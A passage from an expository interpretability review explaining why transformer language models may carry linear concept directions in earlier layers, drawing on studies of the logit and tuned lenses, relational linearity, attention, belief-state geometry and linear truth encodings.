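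Nanda and colleagues found that this order often reverses from about the 30th move on, when the model has the right moves in an earlier layer than the full board, perhaps because simpler rules are enough once few tiles are empty. The model still used the board late in the game, since editing it changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit.

Nanda and colleagues traced the linear direction for whether a tile is empty back to the model's input. A tile is empty until someone plays there, and each move has its own token. Attention heads in the first layer multiply each past move's input vector by fixed matrices and copy the result to the current position. For each tile, this result points almost opposite to the probe's "empty" direction, with an average cosine of −0.86. Linear probes distinguished empty tiles from filled ones with 76.8% accuracy before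 this attention step and 98.9% after it. Ownership is harder to explain because a disc can change sides many times in a game, and Nanda and colleagues left open why the model represents it linearly.

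## What could carry linearity back to earlier layers

Next-token probabilities alone cannot prove that earlier layers have linear concept directions, but a transformer's design and training data could still favour them.

### The direct path

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final stream is a sum. In a model with L layers, write h_ℓ for the stream after layer ℓ and u_m for everything that layer m adds. Then

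h_L = h_ℓ + u_(ℓ+1) + … + u_L

Let s(x) be the number by which RMSNorm divides h_L, and G the diagonal matrix of its learned scales. Then λ(x) = Gh_L/s(x), and the log-odds of two tokens whose vectors differ by Δ is

λ(x)·Δ = [h_ℓ·GΔ + u_(ℓ+1)·GΔ + … + u_L·GΔ] / s(x)

The first term is the direct path from layer ℓ to the output. If the token differences for gender are parallel, so are the vectors GΔ. Gender then has a single direction that is the same at every layer, and any block can raise the log-odds of all gender pairs at once by adding a vector along it.

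This makes it easy for an early layer to write a concept in the form the output needs, but does not force it to. The later terms also depend on h_ℓ and can outweigh the direct one. For example, if s(x) = 1 and the direct term is 2, but the later layers contribute −3, the log-odds is −1. An early layer can also store gender in a part of the stream whose inner product with every GΔ is zero, and later layers can then convert it to the form the output needs.

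### Reading earlier layers with the token vectors

The logit lens (2020) shows how much the direct path carries. It drops the later terms, applies the final normalisation to h_ℓ, and takes inner products with the token vectors as if layer ℓ were the last. In GPT models, its predictions often made sense. But Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found the method unreliable for other models. In their example from GPT-Neo 2.7B, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21.

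Their tuned lens first replaces h_ℓ with A_ℓh_ℓ + b_ℓ. They train the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ separately for each layer to bring the lens's predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses in a 12-layer model on 204,800 tokens. The table shows how often each lens's top prediction was the correct next token.

| Vector | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
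|---|---|---|
| Input vector | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| After layer 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| After layer 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| After layer 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| After layer 11 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| After layer 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The gap can be much larger. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), accuracy at middle layers was about 5–8% with the logit lens and 30–36% with a learned linear lens. The paper attributes this gap to the middle layers using a rotated version of the output's coordinates.

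A rotation of this kind would change concept directions but preserve their linearity. Apart from the normalisation, the tuned lens computes the log-odds of a pair as

(A_ℓh_ℓ + b_ℓ)·GΔ = h_ℓ·(A_ℓᵀGΔ) + constant

If token differences Δ are parallel, so are the vectors A_ℓᵀGΔ. The token direction for gender therefore has a counterpart in layer ℓ that works as a probe for every gender pair, wherever the lens reproduces the final log-odds. But the lens is itself a trained linear probe, so its success is evidence of linear structure and doesn't explain why that structure exists. The lens is also least accurate in the early layers.

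The lens's top guesses in those layers have little to do with the text. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied tuned lenses to four models on Wikipedia passages. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens accounted for more than 75% of top guesses, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Across the models, later layers replaced roughly 60–80% of the early top guesses.

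On multiple-choice questions, the valid answers, such as A, B, C and D, typically rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the later layers chose between them. Gupta and colleagues checked this without a lens by copying a vector from a question about sentiment into the same layer during a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with one of the four letters when they copied the vector at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a late one. The direct path may therefore explain directions in later layers, but concepts that are linear in the first few layers probably need another explanation.

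### Later layers as a nearly linear map

The log-odds argument would also reach an earlier layer if the layers after it were close to linear for the texts in question. Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this for factual relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. For a fixed relation, let F be the function that turns the subject's vector s at an earlier layer into the last-layer vector that predicts the object. Near an example s₀,

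F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

where J is the matrix of F's derivatives at s₀. For instance, if F(s) = s² and s₀ = 1, the approximation is 1 + 2(s − 1). At s = 1.1 this gives 1.2, close to the true 1.21, but at s = 3 it gives 5 instead of 9. Averaging J and F(s₀) − Js₀ over a few examples gives the W and b of the formula that Merullo and colleagues compared with word counts, F(s) ≈ Ws + b.

The log-odds between two objects is then approximately s·(WᵀΔ) + b·Δ. Parallel token differences Δ again give parallel probe directions WᵀΔ in the earlier layer. Adding a vector v in that layer steers the concept if Wv is a context direction. But each relation has its own W, so the same concept could have different directions in two kinds of prompt.

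The approximation did better than random guessing on every relation and predicted the model's behaviour on most of them. It failed for companies and their chief executives. GPT-J named 69 executives correctly, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched the model in more than 6% of cases.

Derivatives at a few points may miss linear structure that a trained probe can find. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) therefore trained probes based on Marconato and colleagues' definition of relational linearity, which they extended to all layers. They gave Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B a text and a question about its language, tense, truthfulness or subjectivity, and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers. They then trained a probe to reproduce these probabilities, whether or not they favoured the correct answer,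 from the model's vector for the text alone.

At the middle layers, the probes matched the models' most likely answers with F1 scores above 0.90 for tense and truthfulness in both models. For language, the score was 0.98 in Llama and 0.62 in Gemma. Llama often misclassified whether a text was subjective, but a probe still predicted its answers with a score of 0.88. Gemma gave nearly the same answer to every question about subjectivity, so that test is uninformative. The derivative method came close to the probes only for truthfulness.

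Language and tense were already easy to read in Llama's early layers, while truthfulness and subjectivity were clearest in the middle. The match with the answer probabilities often worsened again in the last layers. This fits the task, because the last layer only has to predict the token that follows the text, and nobody has yet asked the question. The structure is therefore strongest in layers where the theorems of Marconato and colleagues do not apply. Valer and colleagues placed the question before the text, whereas the original definition places it after, so they did not test that definition exactly.

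### Attention as another softmax

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues mention attention as another place where a model applies a softmax to inner products. This raises the possibility of using the log-odds argument inside the network. An attention head computes a query vector q_i at the current position i and a key vector k_j at every position j up to and including i. If these vectors have length m, the share of attention that goes to position j is proportional to exp(q_i·k_j/√m). The denominator cancels as before, so for two positions j and l,

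log (share of j / share of l) = q_i·(k_j − k_l)/√m

In an attention head, the query takes the place of λ(x) and the keys take the place of the token vectors, so a token pair becomes a pair of positions. For a head that attends from a verb to its subject, one position might hold "cats" and the other "cat". Suppose that the log-odds of attending to the plural noun over the singular one for any noun pair were a positive multiple of the log-odds for any other pair, and that this multiple were the same for every query. If the queries also spanned all m dimensions, the differences between plural and singular keys would be parallel.

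This premise is hard to justify. Regularities in language can explain regular next-token log-odds because text determines which tokens should follow. But text doesn't specify where a head should attend, and many attention patterns can lead to the same predictions. The network also computes keys anew from each text instead of taking them from a fixed table. LLaMA models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the attention log-odds also change with the distance between tokens.

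Even if the premise held, it would restrict only part of the residual stream. In LLaMA-2 7B, each head multiplies the normalised 4,096-dimensional stream by a matrix to get keys of dimension m = 128. Parallel keys therefore leave at least 3,968 of the stream's dimensions unconstrained. The 32 heads in a layer could together cover the whole stream, but the premise would have to hold for each head separately.

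Attention may favour linear codes for a simpler reason. Once a head has set its attention shares, it multiplies the normalised vector at each position by a fixed matrix B and adds up the results, weighted by those shares. A concept direction v at the source becomes Bv at the destination, as with the "empty" directions in the Othello model. If gender is coded linearly, B can copy it and leave out the rest. Linear codes are therefore useful for information that other positions need, although this does not prove that training finds them.

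### Hidden states that affect later tokens

Attention lets later positions use intermediate vectors from earlier ones, so an intermediate vector can help predict tokens far ahead even if it has no effect on the next token. Later positions don't use the last layer's output, so information for predicting those distant tokens has to be available earlier in the network.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied this with hidden Markov models, which move between unobserved states and emit a token at each step. The best possible predictor tracks a belief state, the posterior probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

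In one of their examples, a process repeats three steps: emit 0, emit 1, emit a random digit. A reader who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next. After "10", the next step is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next token is therefore 0 with probability 0.5 in both cases. But the token after that is certain to be 0 if the reader saw "01", and has only a 0.25 chance of being 0 if the reader saw "10".

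The log-odds identity cannot explain how a model represents this difference, because the next-token log-odds are the same after both texts. If the token differences span all d dimensions, a model with exact predictions must give both texts the same context vector.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two such processes and used linear regression to predict the belief state from the residual stream. In the first process, which has three hidden states and three tokens, the belief states form a fractal pattern, and the regression recovered it from the final layer's 64-dimensional vectors. When they shuffled the belief states across texts, the pattern disappeared. However, beliefs in this process are a linear function of next-token probabilities, so the result does not show that the model stored anything beyond its next-token prediction.

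The second process emits two random bits, then 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. The regression failed on every individual layer, including the final one, but worked on the vectors of all layers joined together. Distances between the fitted points matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The model had therefore kept information about tokens beyond the next one, though no single layer encoded it linearly.

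Part of the appeal of a linear code is that the probability of any continuation w is a weighted sum of the entries of the belief state:

p(w|x) = Σ_s p(s|x) p(w|s)

where s runs over the hidden states. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) derives this for continuations of any length. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) uses a similar formula to justify linear probes, but assumes that the residual stream already contains the belief state. The formula shows why posteriors are useful and does not require a network to store them linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that predicts the second process perfectly without a linear code for the beliefs.

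### Probabilities and their logarithms

The belief-state experiments test for posteriors, while Liu and colleagues' theorem concerns log-posteriors, which can give different concept directions. Suppose royalty and gender are independent given a text, and rewording the text raises the probability of "female" from 0.5 to 0.9. The table shows how this changes the posterior and log-posterior of the four combinations of royalty and gender.

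| Combination | Change in posterior, 10% royal | Change in posterior, 90% royal | Change in log-posterior, both texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male commoner | −0.36 | −0.04 | −1.61 |
| Female commoner | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Male royal | −0.04 | −0.36 | −1.61 |
| Female royal | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

The log-posteriors change by the same vector in both texts, but the changes in the posteriors themselves have a cosine of only 0.22, so gender has no single direction in the posterior. A linear probe can still compute the probability of "female" exactly from the posterior by adding the entries for female commoners and female royals. In a layer that stores joint posteriors, a concept can therefore have a perfect linear probe but no steering direction.

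Storing a separate posterior for each concept would restore the shared direction. *Transformers learn factored representations* reports this arrangement in transformers trained on several hidden processes at once, where each process has its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others.

Even for one yes-or-no concept, probability and log-odds codes respond differently to evidence. Suppose the odds start even and three independent clues each favour "female" by three to one. The probability rises to 0.75, 0.90 and 0.96, in smaller and smaller steps, while the log-odds rises by 1.1 each time. A network that adds a fixed vector for each clue therefore accumulates log-odds and needs a nonlinear step to turn them into probabilities.

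*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) traced such a process in 45 models with about 4,000 parameters each. The training sequences consisted of triplets, each containing a two-valued cause and two effects in random order. If each effect matches the cause with probability 0.9, one effect gives log-odds of 2.2, two that agree give 4.4, and two that disagree cancel out. After attention, the residual stream had a coordinate for which value of the cause the evidence favoured. The final layer normalisation then turned this into an approximate posterior. The same mechanism worked for a held-out set of symbols, even though the models had never had to infer the cause from both effects for those symbols.

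### Belief states in larger models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues looked for belief states in six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026). Each prompt contained 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they designed for the study. The language models had to work out the process from the prompt. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, and the best layer ranged from early to late.

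The researchers also found that, in two of the four families of processes, the residual stream predicted the beliefs better than the exact next-token probabilities or their logarithms did. The logarithms could also be read linearly from the stream, although no linear map can compute them from the beliefs.

Steering experiments by Balcells and colleagues gave some evidence about the order of computation. When they changed the belief state at a layer after roughly the first third of the network, the log-probabilities in later layers usually changed to match. When they changed it in an earlier layer, the network tended to restore the original values. This pattern is consistent with a model that first computes posteriors and then converts them to the logarithms that the output softmax needs, but the Gemma models did not show it clearly.

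Next-token probabilities are a linear function of beliefs, so steering a belief usually changes those probabilities too. When the researchers steered beliefs without changing the probabilities, they could still read the new belief in later layers, but they did not establish whether the new belief affected later predictions. High R² values also require careful interpretation, because vectors from sequences with little or no memory predicted many of the beliefs surprisingly well.

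The evidence is weaker for ordinary prose. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had Gemma-2 2B write text while a steering vector pushed it towards one of eight unrelated features. The features were arranged in a ring, and the active one occasionally switched to a neighbour. A 110-million-parameter transformer trained only on this text learned to track the active feature. A probe on the best layer reached an R² of 0.49 and identified the active feature 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew the whole process.

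Jerpelea also averaged the model's vectors for each of the eight features, using only text from before the first switch. The averages lay partly on a ring in the right order, and the ring accounted for 38% of their variance. A model trained on text with random switches had no such ring, though it tracked the active feature nearly as well. How a model represents its uncertainty about a concept is therefore a separate question from how it arranges the concept's values.

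Posteriors are not always represented linearly either. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that a language model's beliefs about the mean and spread of a distribution lay on smoothly curved surfaces.

### How a truth direction can form

Truth has no natural token pairs, but it can still help a model predict later text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that false statements tend to occur together, so a model that has just read one should expect more. In a collection of 2,913 news articles with labels for the factuality of events, two events from the same article were both marked as certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance.

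They trained small transformers on sequences of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". In most sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A model that detects a wrong first attribute should therefore assign less probability to the correct second attribute.

Training had two phases in the main experiment, where 99% of sequences were true. The one-layer model first memorised the right attributes, within about 1,000 batches. At that point, it predicted the right second attribute even after a false first one. A linear truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and the model became less confident after false statements at roughly the same time.

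The researchers worked out the mechanism in a simplified version of the model. Attention adds the attribute that the model has stored for the subject and subtracts the attribute stated in the text. It also compares the subject with the subject that belongs to the stated attribute. These terms cancel when the statement is true, but leave a remainder that depends on the words when it is false. The remainders point in many directions around zero, so no straight boundary separates true statements from false ones.

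Normalisation creates the linear boundary between true and false statements. Suppose every vector also has a constant coordinate of 1. A true statement with no remainder has length 1, so this coordinate stays at 1 after division by the length. A false statement with a remainder of length 2 has total length √5, so its constant coordinate shrinks to 0.45. A linear probe on that coordinate can then separate the two. The same division makes the logits larger after true statements, which raises the model's confidence. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation this model has no linear separator at the first attribute. In the fully trained one-layer models, a linear probe also worked only after normalisation.

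This explanation relies on next-token training but not on proportional log-odds between token pairs. Llama-3 8B matches some of its predictions. A linear probe separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and late layers. The right answer was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after true ones. Adding the difference between the average true and false vectors at layer 11 tended to make the right answer more likely again. Ravfogel and colleagues regard their small model as a proof of concept and think large models are unlikely to use exactly the same mechanism.
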